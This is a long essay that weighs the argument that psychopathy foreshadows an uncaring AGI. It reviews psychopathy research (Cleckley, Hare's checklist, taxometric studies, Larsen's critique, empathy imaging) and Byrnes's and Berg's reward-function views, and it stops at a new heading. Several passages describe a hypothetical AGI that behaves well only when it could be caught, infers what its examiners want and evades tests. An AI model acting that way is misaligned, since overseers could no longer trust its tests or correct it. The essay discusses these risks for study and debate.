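# Psychopathy as a model of intelligence without functioning social instincts

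## Psychopathy and the argument that it foreshadows an uncaring AGI

Psychopathy is a personality construct that combines callousness, shallow emotion and manipulation with impulsive, antisocial conduct. Specialists have argued for most of a century about what the term should cover. Cooperman (2026), in *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?*, describes one recent critic, Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, who holds that there are no psychopaths. In the simpler popular image, a psychopath is a clever, charming person who reads other people well and does not care what happens to them.

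Some writers on AI safety have taken up that image because it seems to show that a human brain can be intelligent without caring about others. They worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that could do more or less any intellectual work a person can. Evolution shaped human brains, and occasionally one still turns out clever and uncaring. An AGI with an engineer's rough copy of human social feeling might turn out that way more often. The strength of this argument depends a good deal on which kind of psychopath one has in mind.

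### Cleckley's patients

In *Operationalizing the Triarchic Conceptualization of Psychopathy* (2010), the psychologist Christopher Patrick traces the concept of psychopathy to the French physician Philippe Pinel, who wrote of *manie sans délire* (insanity without delirium) in people who were impulsively violent but otherwise seemed sane. Later psychiatrists applied the word "psychopathic" to so many conditions, from swindling to hypochondria, that it meant very little. The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley wrote *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) to give it a definite meaning again.

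About an eighth of the patients at the Georgia state hospital where Cleckley worked fitted no existing diagnosis, according to The New Republic's *The Man Who Invented the “Psychopath”*. They talked pleasantly, reasoned soundly and easily passed mental examinations, but their lives were a wreck. One of them, a boxer and military veteran called Max, modelled religious figures out of chewed bread and gave them to the staff. He used this talent to justify requests to go out and buy paints, then to have a private room as a studio, and then to be paroled. The staff granted them all, and soon after his release he got into a bar fight and beat his wife. Another patient's mother thought her daughter did intend to stop doing terrible things, but "she doesn't mean it enough to matter."

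Cleckley drew sixteen criteria from fifteen such histories. Some describe the mask of sanity, including charm, good intelligence, the absence of delusions and nervousness, and the rarity of suicide. Others describe conduct, such as unreliability, failure to learn from experience, antisocial acts without adequate motive, and the lack of a life plan. The rest mostly concern honesty and feeling, and include lying, lack of remorse, an incapacity for love, and a general poverty of emotion.

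Cleckley's patients would steal or forge for tiny stakes at risks that no ordinary crook would accept. Only a few were habitually violent. Sooner or later they ruined whatever was going well, whether a job or a swindle. Cleckley also described a businessman, a scientist, a physician and a psychiatrist who kept their careers going, but he counted them as incomplete manifestations of the disorder.

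Cleckley attributed all of this to a single cause, a flattening of emotional response so thorough that nothing in life seems serious to the patient. He compared it to total colour blindness. Someone who has never seen colour can still learn that blood is red and grass is green, and can use the words correctly. Cleckley's patient learns what people say about grief or love in the same way. Because he has never felt either, he has nothing to compare the words with and so cannot notice what he lacks.

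### Hare's checklist

Cleckley's criteria described psychopathy more than they measured it. Robert Hare, a Canadian psychologist who studied prisoners, turned them into a scored test, whose current version is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). An assessor interviews the person, reads their records, and scores each of 20 items 0 if it does not apply, 1 if it applies in part, and 2 if it clearly applies. Totals range from 0 to 40, and researchers often use 30 as the cut-off for psychopathy.

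Hare sorts the items into two factors according to which scores tend to rise and fall together across large groups of people. Factor 1, the interpersonal-affective factor, has eight items. Four concern dealings with people (glib charm, grandiosity, pathological lying, conning others) and four concern feeling (lack of remorse, shallow emotion, callousness, refusal to accept responsibility). Factor 2, the lifestyle-antisocial factor, has ten. Five concern a way of life (craving stimulation, living off others, having no realistic long-term goals, impulsivity, irresponsibility) and five concern rule-breaking (poor self-control when provoked, behaviour problems in childhood, juvenile delinquency, breaches of bail or parole, a wide variety of crimes). Promiscuity and a string of short marriages count towards the total score but belong to neither factor.

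Two people can reach the same total by quite different routes. Take two invented prisoners, Daniel and Peter, who both score 30.

| PCL-R items | Maximum | Daniel | Peter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealings with people (Factor 1) | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Feeling (Factor 1) | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Way of life (Factor 2) | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Rule-breaking (Factor 2) | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Promiscuity, short marriages | 4 | 2 | 4 |
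| Total | 40 | 30 | 30 |

Daniel sold shares in companies that did not exist. He befriended his victims over months, and he felt nothing when one of them lost her house. He has the maximum score on every Factor 1 item. He also lives off other people, bores easily, lets everybody down and has no plan beyond the next fraud, but he does nothing on impulse. He stayed out of trouble as a child and he keeps his temper, so his only points for rule-breaking come from jumping bail and from convictions for half a dozen types of offence.

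Peter has been in trouble since he was nine. He stole cars at fourteen, gets into fights, and has broken every parole. That gives him the full 20 points on Factor 2, and his chaotic love life adds 4. He lies habitually and occasionally cons people. He gets middling scores on remorse, callousness and blaming others, and 0 on shallow emotion because he weeps sincerely over his daughter.

Only Daniel resembles the person in the AI argument. The items outside Factor 1 add up to at most 24, so nobody can reach the usual cut-off of 30 without at least 6 points from Factor 1. But somebody who scores the full 16 points on Factor 1, and who holds down a job, plans ahead, stays married and breaks no laws, has a total of only 16. The usual cut-off therefore excludes the purest case of intelligence without concern.

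### Boldness, meanness and disinhibition

In 2009, Patrick, Don Fowles and Robert Krueger proposed describing psychopathy by three traits instead of one total score, and Patrick's 2010 manual provides a short scale for each. Boldness covers social assertiveness, calm under stress and a taste for adventure. Meanness covers callousness, a lack of attachment to others and a readiness to exploit them. Disinhibition covers acting on urges, failing to plan and being unreliable. Boldness and disinhibition are largely independent, so fearlessness is a poor predictor of whether someone can hold down a job.

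In these terms Cleckley's patients were bold and disinhibited. In 2016 the psychologists Cristina Crego and Thomas Widiger gave Cleckley's case descriptions to people who didn't know the theory, and they rated the patients very high on traits related to boldness. The concept of meanness comes more from mid-twentieth-century crime researchers, who studied prisoners and found them cold, hostile and predatory, whereas Cleckley's patients had been affable.

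The AI argument is mostly about the callous side of meanness. Boldness matters less, and disinhibition is barely relevant, since a system that could not plan or hold back an urge would hardly qualify as an AGI.

### What psychopathy is not

Psychopathy is not a diagnosis in the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders. The nearest entry is antisocial personality disorder, and *Psychopathy and the DSM* (Crego and Widiger, 2014) traces the controversy over how the two are related from the manual's first edition to its fifth. From 1980 onwards, the manual's editors based the diagnosis mainly on conduct that different clinicians could agree on, such as stealing, assault and irresponsible parenting. To qualify, an adult must meet three of seven criteria, only one of which is lack of remorse, and have a history of conduct problems before the age of fifteen. The New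 Republic points out that the criteria are much broader than those for psychopathy and leave out lack of empathy and shallow emotion. Peter would easily qualify, but Daniel would not, because he behaved well as a boy.

Sadism is pleasure in other people's pain, so a sadist has to notice the pain and respond to it emotionally. The psychopath in the AI argument is indifferent to it. Some people may have both traits, but the traits suggest different dangers, since a sadistic agent hurts people to enjoy their suffering, while an indifferent one hurts them because they are in its way.

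Despite the similar names, psychosis has little in common with psychopathy. It means losing contact with reality, through delusions, hallucinations or disordered thinking. Cleckley made the absence of such signs one of his criteria for psychopathy.

Callous-unemotional traits are low guilt, low concern for others and shallow emotion, and psychologists measure them mainly in children and adolescents. They correspond roughly to the PCL-R items on emotion, leaving out those on charm, conning and criminal record. A child who has these traits does not necessarily become a psychopathic adult. Many writers on AI prefer the word "sociopath", which is still used in popular culture but is not a recognized term in psychiatry today. In the AI debate it means much the same as "psychopath".

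### Reward functions and social instincts

The engineering half of the argument starts from reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries things, receives a score for what happens, and adjusts itself to score higher in future. The reward function, which computes the score, shapes what the agent comes to want but is not the same as what it wants. For example, the human brain rewards the taste of sugar, and a person may grow fond of a particular bakery as a result.

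Steven Byrnes, a former physicist who has worked on AGI safety since 2021, studies what he calls brain-like AGI, a hypothetical AGI that learns and plans by the same kind of algorithm as the human brain. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) classes it as a form of "actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning". "Model-based" means that the agent uses a model of the world to predict what an action would lead to before taking it. A critic estimates how good the predicted outcome would be, and an actor chooses what to do. Programmers write the reward function and can make it anything they like, and Byrnes regards that choice as by far the most important place to intervene.

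Evolution gave people their reward function. Parts of it concern food and warmth, and other parts are social instincts, the innate drives that make other people's feelings and opinions rewarding or unpleasant to us. Byrnes proposes that two of these instincts matter most for decent behaviour. Sympathy Reward is pleasure when a friend seems to feel good and displeasure when a friend seems to feel bad. Approval Reward applies when the other person is thinking about us, so a friend's admiration is pleasant and a friend's contempt hurts. He thinks Sympathy Reward leads to compassion, while Approval Reward leads to pride, a self-image worth protecting, and a habit of following norms. He also describes a Schadenfreude Reward, which reverses Sympathy Reward for enemies, and he would leave it out of an AGI.

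The scheme gives a mechanical interpretation of the distinction psychologists draw between cognitive and affective empathy. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks or feels, and affective empathy is being moved by it, as when someone else's distress is distressing. A planning agent has reason to acquire cognitive empathy whatever its goals are, because it has to predict people. But affective empathy has to come from the reward function, and if the programmers do not write it in, the agent could model human feelings superbly without caring about them.

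Byrnes therefore proposes finding out how the human social instincts work and writing something like them into an AGI's reward function. He argues that a good upbringing would not be a substitute, because people have raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth in loving human homes and the animals did not grow up to be like people. He does not want to copy human instincts exactly, since they also produce bloodlust and status-seeking, and since an AGI would not grow up in a human body, in a human culture or at human speed. He doubts that neuroscientists will deliver a complete account of the circuitry behind these instincts, and has suggested that a more realistic hope is to understand the fifth of it that produces four-fifths of the effect.

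### The argument in steps

Cameron Berg made the comparison at length in *Computational signatures of psychopathy*, published on the forum LessWrong on 19 December 2022. Berg had studied cognitive science at Yale and now does alignment research at the company AE Studio. He counted AI with psychopathic behaviour among the worst outcomes he could imagine, and saw no strong reason to think it implausible in a system that chooses its actions by reward and operates among other agents. He explained much of the first factor of the PCL-R by a failure to take other people's perspective automatically, and much of the second by poor learning from punishment. He therefore advised against ever building an AI agent that lacks either ability.

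Byrnes has a similar worry about artificial superintelligence (ASI). *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) argues that a powerful brain-like agent would be ruthless unless its makers built in something to play the role that social instincts play in people. A reader who commented on Berg's post combined the two concerns, writing that brain-like AI could be good, because so much research exists on human-like agents, but very bad if its builders only get it almost right.

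Crable uses the same vocabulary in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article on research at the University of Southern California, but applies it to today's language models, which sometimes give advice that many users would find amoral. This comparison concerns behaviour and does not depend on any claim about missing instincts.

Neither Berg nor Byrnes sets the argument out in quite this form, but its premises are these:

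1. Some people have intact intelligence and little concern for others.
2. The cause is a fault in their social instincts.
3. Such faults arise easily, even in brains that evolution has shaped for social life.
4. An engineered copy of the social instincts would be less faithful to the human pattern than a human brain is.
5. So an AGI with such a copy would tend to be psychopath-like: it would model people well but give their welfare no weight except as a means to its goals.

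Each of these claims is disputed. The first depends heavily on the word "intact", and Cleckley's patients, who threw away one success after another, fit it poorly. Psychologists have proposed several alternatives to the second, including weak fear and poor learning from punishment. Even the word "fault" is disputed. In a comment on Berg's post, Byrnes objected to the talk of deficits, arguing that nothing in a psychopath's brain need be broken. Some settings may just be unusual, so that psychopaths find different things rewarding and unpleasant from other people.

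The third premise depends on how common psychopathy is, and on whether natural selection failed to prevent it or maintained it because it brought some advantage. The fourth compares the human brain with an engineered system that nobody has built, whose designers could test it, correct it, and give it more sympathy than any human has. The inference to the conclusion assumes that errors in the copy would mostly make the AGI care less. Byrnes also considers the opposite error, in which an AGI cares so much about the supposed welfare of teddy bears that it diverts resources from people to them.

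An uncaring AGI might still be manageable if something other than concern kept it in line, as fear of prison or disgrace does for many uncaring people. Those who find the argument alarming add that incentives would not restrain such a mind, for two separate reasons. Berg argues that psychopaths learn badly from punishment, so penalties do little to stop them from repeating what they did. The other reason assumes an agent that learns very well. If it behaves well only because of the consequences, it has no motive to do so once it can escape them. In Byrnes's example, the lesson that it is bad to lie becomes the lesson that it is bad to get caught lying. The first agent would be reckless and the second careful, so evidence that human psychopaths are reckless bears on them differently.

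The remaining claim is that tests would not expose such an AGI before it mattered. Cleckley thought that nobody could see the disorder properly in a consulting room, and that a doctor had to observe patients in the marketplace, the saloon and the church. An AGI with a good model of its examiners could presumably work out which answers they wanted. The examiners could instead place it in a simulated world and watch what it does, but the reader who warned of a near miss pointed out that this works only if they can check that the simulation has fooled the AGI.

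## Whether psychopathy is a kind, a matter of degree, or no single thing

The usual PCL-R cut-off of 30 does not show that psychopaths are a separate kind of person, because anyone can draw a cut-off on a scale. A tailor may call every customer over 190 centimetres tall without supposing that tall people are a separate kind. Still, both the cut-off and the word "psychopath" suggest that everybody either is a psychopath or is not.

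Psychologists use the word "taxon" for a category with a real boundary in nature. If psychopathy is a taxon, psychopaths differ from other people as cats differ from dogs, and careful measurement should reveal two groups even where their scores overlap. If it is a continuum, everybody is callous to some degree, and the difference between prisoners who score 31 and 29 is about the same as the difference between those who score 29 and 27. Psychopathy may also be no single thing, in which case high scorers have different problems with different causes and should have little in common beyond the behavior that raised their scores.

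Whether psychopathy is a kind or a matter of degree bears on what causes it. Ruscio and Wang (2022) explain in *Taxometric Analysis* that a continuum may result from many influences that add up, such as genes and stresses. A category needs something more abrupt, such as one specific cause that a person either has or lacks, or several causes that have no effect until together they push someone over a threshold.

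### How to look for a hidden category

A plain chart of people's scores will not settle the matter, because errors of measurement can blur two groups into a single hump. In the 1960s the psychologist Paul Meehl and his colleagues began to develop statistical methods for finding categories that a chart would hide. One of them has the ungainly name MAMBAC, for "mean above minus below a cut". It needs at least two measures of the trait, say a score for lying and a score for callousness, and works like this:

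1. Line people up from the lowest score for lying to the highest.
2. Cut the line near the bottom, and subtract the average callousness of the people below the cut from the average callousness of those above it.
3. Move the cut up a little and do the same again, until it is near the top.
4. Plot the differences against the position of the cut.

Suppose half of 100 prisoners belong to a real category. Its members average 8 for callousness and the others average 2. All the members lie more than all the non-members, but within each group lying and callousness are unrelated. If the prisoners are ranked by how much they lie, a cut in the middle separates the groups perfectly, and average callousness is 6 points higher above the cut than below it. If the cut moves up until only ten people are above it, the 40 members now below it raise the average there to about 4.7, and the difference falls to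 3.3. Moving the cut down also shrinks the difference, because non-members then lower the average above it. A curve of the difference at each cut therefore peaks at the boundary between the groups.

Now imagine 100 prisoners with no distinct category among them. Their lying scores follow a bell curve, and callousness rises steadily with lying. A cut in the middle leaves many near-average people on both sides, so the difference in average callousness is modest. A cut near the top gives a larger difference because it compares a few extreme liars, who are also extremely callous, with everybody else. A cut near the bottom does too, because the few people below it are unusually honest and kind. Plotting the difference for each cut therefore gives a dish-shaped curve, lowest in the middle.

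| Prisoners above the cut | Difference if there is a category | Difference if there is a continuum |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| 50 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

(The last column assumes that callousness rises by 2 points for each standard deviation of lying, the usual unit of spread.)

Real curves are seldom this tidy. When most people score low and a few score high, a continuum can produce a curve that climbs towards the right, and so can a small category. Researchers now deal with this by simulating two sets of artificial data that match the real data in sample size, spread and correlations. They build a category into one set and a continuum into the other, run MAMBAC on everything, and measure how far the real curve lies from each artificial one. The result is the comparison curve fit index (CCFI):

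CCFI = distance from the continuum curve ÷ (distance from the continuum curve + distance from the category curve)

An index near 0 favours a continuum, and one near 1 favours a category. Researchers usually treat values between 0.45 and 0.55 as ambiguous.

### The search for a category of psychopaths

Harris, Rice and Quinsey (1994), in *Psychopathy as a Taxon*, studied 653 serious offenders at a maximum-security institution and concluded that psychopaths are a discrete class. The offenders' problem behaviour in childhood also supported this conclusion, but their adult criminal records varied continuously and were not enough on their own to identify the class.

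Even if this were right, it would not help the AI argument much. Guay, Ruscio and colleagues (2007) point out in *A Taxometric Analysis of the Latent Structure of Psychopathy* that the category appeared only in the analyses of Factor 2, the items on lifestyle and rule-breaking. Peter, the car thief, might therefore belong to a separate kind of person, but there was no evidence that people as cold as Daniel, the swindler, form one.

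Guay and colleagues also doubt that the category existed. Harris and colleagues had scored their subjects from files alone, which often contain little about a prisoner's feelings. A rater who lacks information for one item may guess from the others, which makes the traits seem more closely linked than they are. The curve seemed peaked partly because the vertical axis covered a small range, and it looks flat when the range is wider.

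Other studies that reported a category had similar weaknesses. In one, a 2005 study of 386 children and adolescents, researchers had added 60 juvenile offenders to a sample drawn mostly from ordinary schools, to improve their chances of finding a category if there was one. But mixing two populations can itself create the appearance of two groups.

Marcus, John and Edens (2004), in *A taxometric analysis of psychopathic personality*, found no category in questionnaires from 309 inmates. Because habitual liars may be unreliable when describing themselves, Edens, Marcus and colleagues (2006), in *Psychopathic, Not Psychopath*, used PCL-R scores from 876 prison inmates and patients in court-ordered drug treatment. They found no category when they tested the same combination of items that had produced one in 1994.

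The study by Guay and colleagues, who included the checklist's creator, Hare, was much larger. It used PCL-R scores for 4,865 male prisoners in Canada and the United States, each based on an interview and a file, and 927 of the men scored 30 or more. None of the curves had the peak that a category should produce. When the analysis covered all four groups of items (dealings with people, feeling, way of life and rule-breaking), the CCFI was about 0.27, both for MAMBAC and for a second method. The four items on feeling alone gave 0.13 and 0.29, while those on rule-breaking gave 0.42 and 0.54. Lack of feeling, the trait that matters to the AI argument, therefore looks more clearly continuous than criminality does.

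Haslam, McGrath and colleagues (2020), in *Dimensions over categories*, then combined 317 findings on many psychological differences. The average CCFI was 0.30 for a group of personality disorders that included psychopathy. Their short list of traits and disorders that might be real categories included autism and problem gambling, but not psychopathy. They also found that researchers who made no simulated comparisons, including Harris and colleagues, had reported categories 58% of the time, compared with 17% for those who made them.

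Larger samples were no more likely to reveal categories, and nearly a fifth of the prisoners in the 2007 study were above the cut-off, which makes it less likely that a rare category was missed because samples were too small. The more serious reservation, which Guay and colleagues acknowledge, is that behaviour can vary smoothly even when its biological causes are distinct. They still thought the evidence was strong enough that lawyers should stop calling defendants psychopaths and instead describe them as "high on measures of psychopathy".

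### Larsen's case against the diagnosis

Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, who teaches forensic epistemology at the University of Toronto, thinks there may be no such thing as psychopathy to measure. In *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), he reviews research from 1980 to 2024 on five common claims: that people with the diagnosis are exceptionally dangerous, that they cannot be treated, that they lack empathy or moral understanding, that their brains are abnormal, and that scientists have a good explanation of the disorder. He concludes that each claim either lacks meaningful support or is false. His essay "There Are No Psychopaths" (Aeon, 2026) makes the same case for a general audience.

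Larsen illustrated the claim about danger on Big Brains, a University of Chicago podcast. Suppose the authorities release one group of offenders with high PCL-R scores and another with low scores. Five years later they call everybody back, and those who have committed another crime put on red T-shirts. Larsen says you could not tell by looking which group had more red shirts. He also says that high scorers benefit from rehabilitation as much as other offenders do.

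Larsen calls psychopathy a zombie idea, meaning that people still believe in it after the evidence has refuted it. He compares it with multiple personality disorder, which Cleckley also helped to promote and which psychiatrists have since redefined. He thinks Cleckley's own patients had more ordinary problems. Some were traumatized veterans, some were addicts, and others were women whose divorces or lesbian relationships offended respectable people in Georgia. Cooperman quotes a similar argument from Larsen's essay about the serial killer Ted Bundy, who was hardly the cool charmer of legend, since he had delusions, misused drugs or alcohol and was socially awkward.

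Much of Larsen's concern is with the courts. Judges and parole boards want to know whether an offender can change, and Larsen argues that they take a diagnosis of psychopathy to mean that the offender cannot. He wants the legal system to stop using psychopathy assessments altogether.

Larsen's most radical claim is that science has never clearly documented a person who fits all the common descriptions of a psychopath. That is a very demanding standard. Someone who felt no remorse or affection but was even-tempered and responded well to treatment would not meet it, yet he would still be an example of intelligence without concern.

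### What his critics can say

Larsen told Big Brains that he had received no negative feedback from colleagues, and that most experts find his conclusions obvious. But Green, a forensic psychologist at City St George's, University of London, resists them in *Why we may be looking at psychopathy all wrong* (2026). She accepts that the evidence is inconsistent, but blames the way researchers define and measure psychopathy. They study both prisoners, who tend to have more of the Factor 2 traits, and students, who may have only the Factor 1 traits. They often use questionnaires, which rely on manipulative people to describe themselves honestly. Short laboratory tasks may also miss how somebody treats a partner or a rival when there is something to gain.

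Green adds that if the traits lie on a continuum, it is no surprise that studies fail to find clear-cut differences between psychopaths and other people. A continuum explains why differences might be small, especially among prisoners. The average PCL-R score in the sample that Guay and colleagues used was 21.9, so the "non-psychopaths" in a prison study may have plenty of psychopathic traits. But it does not explain why there should be no difference at all, since people high on a continuous trait can still differ on average from people low on it. Green's complaint that the tests are too narrow is more promising, but somebody has to build better tests and find the difference, or the complaint could be used to dismiss any negative result.

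A better answer to Larsen is that a scale can be useful without measuring a disease. A credit score combines late payments, debts and other facts into a number that helps a bank predict who will default. A bad score is not a disease, and people who have one may have got into debt for different reasons. A scale of this kind only needs to produce similar scores when different assessors use it, and to predict something. For it to measure a disease, the condition it measures would also need a common mechanism.

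The PCL-R does fairly well as a scale. In the data Guay and colleagues analysed, agreement between trained raters was 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. Green cites recent evidence that scores help identify who will reoffend or misbehave in custody. This is compatible with Larsen's view that the difference in reoffending is tiny and that other risk tools do better.

Still, a PCL-R score that predicts crime is weak evidence about a person's feelings. Half of the items concern lifestyle and rule-breaking, and people who have often broken rules are likely to break them again, whatever they feel about it. The PCL-R could therefore predict crime reasonably well even if Larsen were right about the disorder.

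### Primary and secondary psychopathy

The psychiatrist Benjamin Karpman argued in 1941 that clinicians were confusing two sorts of patient. In his view, primary psychopaths were callous and free of anxiety. Secondary psychopaths behaved much the same way, but because of some other condition, and were often anxious or unhappy.

Modern researchers have found something like this in people with high PCL-R scores. In 2004 Hicks and colleagues gave such people a personality questionnaire and used a clustering program to sort them by their answers. According to Guay and colleagues, who regard this study as the most compelling demonstration of the two variants, two groups fit the answers best. The "stable" psychopaths were calm under stress, socially dominant, willing to take risks and not close to anybody. The "aggressive" ones were hostile, poorly controlled and full of negative emotion. *Psychopathy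 Subgroups*, a study of offenders that used a related method, also found two main groups, one manipulative and one explosive.

These groups need not be natural kinds, since a clustering program can also divide a continuum into groups. But they show that a high total score is a poor guide to someone's emotional life. The stable group is close to what Karpman meant by primary psychopathy and to the psychopath in the AI argument. Members of the aggressive group are very unlikely to lack emotion in general.

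Guay and colleagues suggest that a category of primary psychopaths might go undetected if the sample also includes secondary psychopaths with the same scores. Researchers could test this by removing the anxious offenders from a sample and repeating the analysis on the rest.

Even within one person, the traits do not look like the effects of a single cause. Donald Lynam, a psychologist who describes psychopathy in terms of ordinary personality traits, found that psychopaths are low on every aspect of agreeableness. But they do not score consistently on neuroticism, the general tendency to negative emotion. Anxiety, anger and impulsiveness tend to occur together in most people, whereas psychopaths are low on anxiety and high on the other two. Other theorists have suggested that impulsiveness alone involves at least four systems in the brain, including those for fear, aggression and the pursuit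 of reward. The checklist items do tend to occur together, so it is fair to call them a syndrome. But different causes may produce the same syndrome in different people, and the evidence fits a mixture of several continuous traits better than one underlying disorder.

### A switch, a dial or a mixture

The taxometric evidence gives little support to the view that psychopathy is a category, which would suggest that concern for others is either on or off. If it were, a small mistake in copying the social instincts might turn that concern off altogether, but examiners would have a definite fault to look for.

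If psychopathy is a continuum, concern for others may also vary by degree, which fits Byrnes's suggestion that a psychopath's brain may simply have unusual settings. A slightly inaccurate copy of the social instincts might then produce an AGI that cares slightly less than people do. But there would be no natural boundary between a safe system and a dangerous one, and a strong goal could outweigh a weak concern for people whenever the two conflicted. The spread of PCL-R scores also doesn't show what would happen if a programmer left out an instinct entirely, because prisoners differ from one another only within the range that human genes and upbringing produce.

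If psychopathy is a mixture of separate traits, there is no single type of psychopath for an AGI to resemble. Berg's account already suggests this, since he attributed the two factors of the PCL-R to different causes. Peter's impulsiveness and Daniel's indifference would be separate engineering problems, and a finding about one might not apply to the other. People who make the AI argument therefore have to specify that they mean indifference to other people's welfare. Even if Larsen is right that nobody fits the whole description of a psychopath, some people might still have that trait. If nobody had it, the argument would lose its human example, but Byrnes's point about reward functions would still hold.

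## Understanding what others feel without being moved by it

In 1923 the German psychiatrist Kurt Schneider argued that psychopaths probably had a faulty capacity for compassion but could understand another person's inner state intellectually, according to Domes (2013). Later experiments partly support him, but they also suggest that psychopaths have some gaps in their understanding of others, and that they can respond emotionally to other people's pain more than Cleckley's comparison with colour blindness implies.

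### Four things called empathy

Suppose a victim of Daniel, the swindler, phones him in tears. He may recognise what she feels, hearing that she is frightened rather than angry. He may take her viewpoint and work out that she still believes in the company and thinks her money is merely late. He may catch her feeling, so that his own stomach tightens. He may also care about it, which means wanting her to be all right even if he gains nothing.

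Recognising a feeling and taking someone's viewpoint are both forms of cognitive empathy, while catching a feeling is the basic form of affective empathy. Caring often follows from catching, but either can occur without the other. A passenger distressed by a baby's crying may just put in earplugs, and a good nurse can care about patients without sharing every pain. Catching feelings also seems to develop before understanding other minds. Zaki (2016), in *Empathy*, dates the beginnings of catching to the first weeks of life and the earliest signs of understanding other minds to around the first birthday. He describes sharing feelings as quick and largely unconscious, and says that working out what somebody thinks takes time and attention.

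Recognizing emotions and taking another person's viewpoint are easy to test because the questions have right answers. Researchers usually use sweating or brain activity to infer whether someone catches another person's emotions. Caring is the hardest to measure and the most important for the argument about AI. Researchers can ask people whether they care, but someone who doesn't can still know what to say.

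### Reading eyes and reacting to tears

In 1997 the psychologist James Blair and three colleagues published an experiment on whether psychopathic offenders catch other people's distress. They showed psychopathic men and other male offenders pictures of people in distress, threatening pictures and neutral ones. They measured how well each man's skin conducted electricity, because conductance rises when emotion makes a person sweat. The psychopaths reacted less than the other men to the distressed people, but about as much to the threats. Their bodies could evidently react emotionally, but other people's suffering triggered little of that reaction.

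In 2003, Rebecca Richell and colleagues, including Blair, showed offenders photographs of eyes, with the rest of the face cut away, and asked them to choose the word that best described what the person was thinking or feeling. Psychopathic offenders did about as well as the others. Jones, Happé and colleagues (2010), in *Feeling, caring, knowing*, count this among three studies in which adult psychopaths seemed perfectly able to take another person's perspective.

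Psychopaths are not uniformly good at recognising emotions, so it is too simple to say that they have normal cognitive empathy and weak affective empathy. Jones and colleagues also cite several studies in which children and adults with psychopathic traits had trouble recognising fear and sadness in faces or voices. *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy* (Flórez, Ferrer and colleagues, 2022) describes a continuing debate about whether psychopathic traits raise or lower cognitive empathy.

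### Empathy on request

A prisoner looking at a picture of a crying stranger might feel little because he cannot feel more, or because nothing has prompted him to try. Researchers can tell these possibilities apart by instructing people to empathise.

Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned the brains of 121 male prisoners, 37 of whom scored 30 or more on the PCL-R. The men saw photographs of hands and feet in ordinary accidents, such as a finger caught in a door, mixed with similar photographs in which nobody got hurt. The researchers told them to imagine the scenes happening to themselves before some blocks of pictures, and to someone else before others.

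When the high scorers imagined the accidents happening to themselves, the brain regions that usually respond to pain responded normally or more strongly than in low scorers. When they imagined the accidents happening to someone else, the response was weaker than in low scorers. One of these regions was the anterior insula, which is active both when people are in pain and when they see others in pain. Men who scored higher on Factor 1, which covers emotions and dealings with people, tended to have a weaker insula response to somebody else's injury. The correlation was only −0.27, so Factor 1 scores account for about 7% of the variation in this response between prisoners.

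High scorers also showed more activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in anticipating rewards, when they imagined somebody else in pain. Decety and colleagues suggest that the high scorers might have enjoyed imagining it. That would make some of them closer to sadists than to the indifferent psychopath of the AI argument, but activity in one region is weak evidence of pleasure.

Harma Meffert and colleagues, who also published in 2013, got a more hopeful result. They scanned psychopathic offenders and a comparison group as both groups watched films of hands, some of which showed a hand being hurt. The researchers also did similar things to the participants' own hands to see which brain regions each person used when feeling the real thing. The offenders activated those regions less than the comparison group while simply watching. When the researchers then asked everyone to empathise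 with the people in the films, the difference almost entirely disappeared, according to Valeria Gazzola, one of the researchers, in Medical Xpress (2013).

The two experiments seem to conflict, because Decety's prisoners were also told to think about another person and still responded weakly. The difference in wording may explain this. Meffert's participants were told to try to feel what the other person felt. Decety's prisoners were told only to imagine the other person's situation, and a man can imagine a door closing on somebody else's finger without trying to feel what that person feels. Giving both instructions to the same prisoners would be a fairly simple way to test this explanation.

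Another doubt about Meffert's result is that the offenders might have thought harder about the other person's pain without feeling anything. Shane and Groat (2018), in *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, tried to address this by asking people to change their own emotions. They scanned 67 people on probation or parole, 15 of whom scored 30 or more, while they looked at pictures of snakes, spiders, corpses and people crying. On some trials the participants just watched, and on others they tried to feel more or less of the emotion the picture gave them.

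When high scorers only watched, several regions of their brains responded less than other people's. When they tried to feel more, the response rose, and no region responded less than it did in other people. Their response was then about as strong as that of low scorers who weren't trying. Mental effort could produce some of this activity, so Shane and Groat compared these trials with trials in which people tried to feel less, which also takes effort. Several emotional regions were still more active when people tried to feel more.

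With only fifteen people, though, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Participants' own ratings of unpleasant pictures averaged 2.39 on a four-point scale when they watched and 2.77 when they tried to feel more, with no significant difference between high and low scorers in either case. It is also unclear why the high scorers reported ordinary feelings even when their brain responses were weak. They may have been saying what they thought people normally say, or a weak response in these regions may not be a reliable sign of a weak feeling.

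### Ability and propensity

Meffert's experiment led two of the researchers, Keysers and Gazzola, to distinguish the ability to empathise when asked from the propensity to do so when nobody asks (*Dissociating the ability and propensity for empathy*, 2014). On this account, psychopaths have much of the ability but little of the propensity. In The Scientist's *Getting Psychopaths to Empathize*, Keysers compared their empathy to a switch: "By default, it seems to be off."

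"Switch" is too strong a word if psychopathy is a matter of degree, since the responses were weaker than usual but not absent. Psychopaths also aren't the only people whose empathy is optional. Scientific American's *Empathy as a choice part 2* treats empathy as a choice that everybody often faces, and often refuses because it can be painful or require sacrifice. Most people have avoided looking at a beggar as they walked past. The difference may be that they had to look away to avoid feeling empathy, whereas a psychopath could look at the beggar and feel very little.

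Keysers and Gazzola suggest that propensity may be the better predictor of whether somebody will help others at a cost to themselves. This is plausible, because in a real emergency nobody instructs people to empathise. But the experiments that inspired the suggestion measured brain activity, not behaviour. An actor can feel real grief during a scene and be cheerful soon afterwards. Similarly, a psychopath who manages to feel a stranger's pain while watching a film may have no wish to do anything about it. Of the four things called empathy, these experiments show that catching can be voluntary, but they provide almost no evidence about caring.

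### Counting another person's dots

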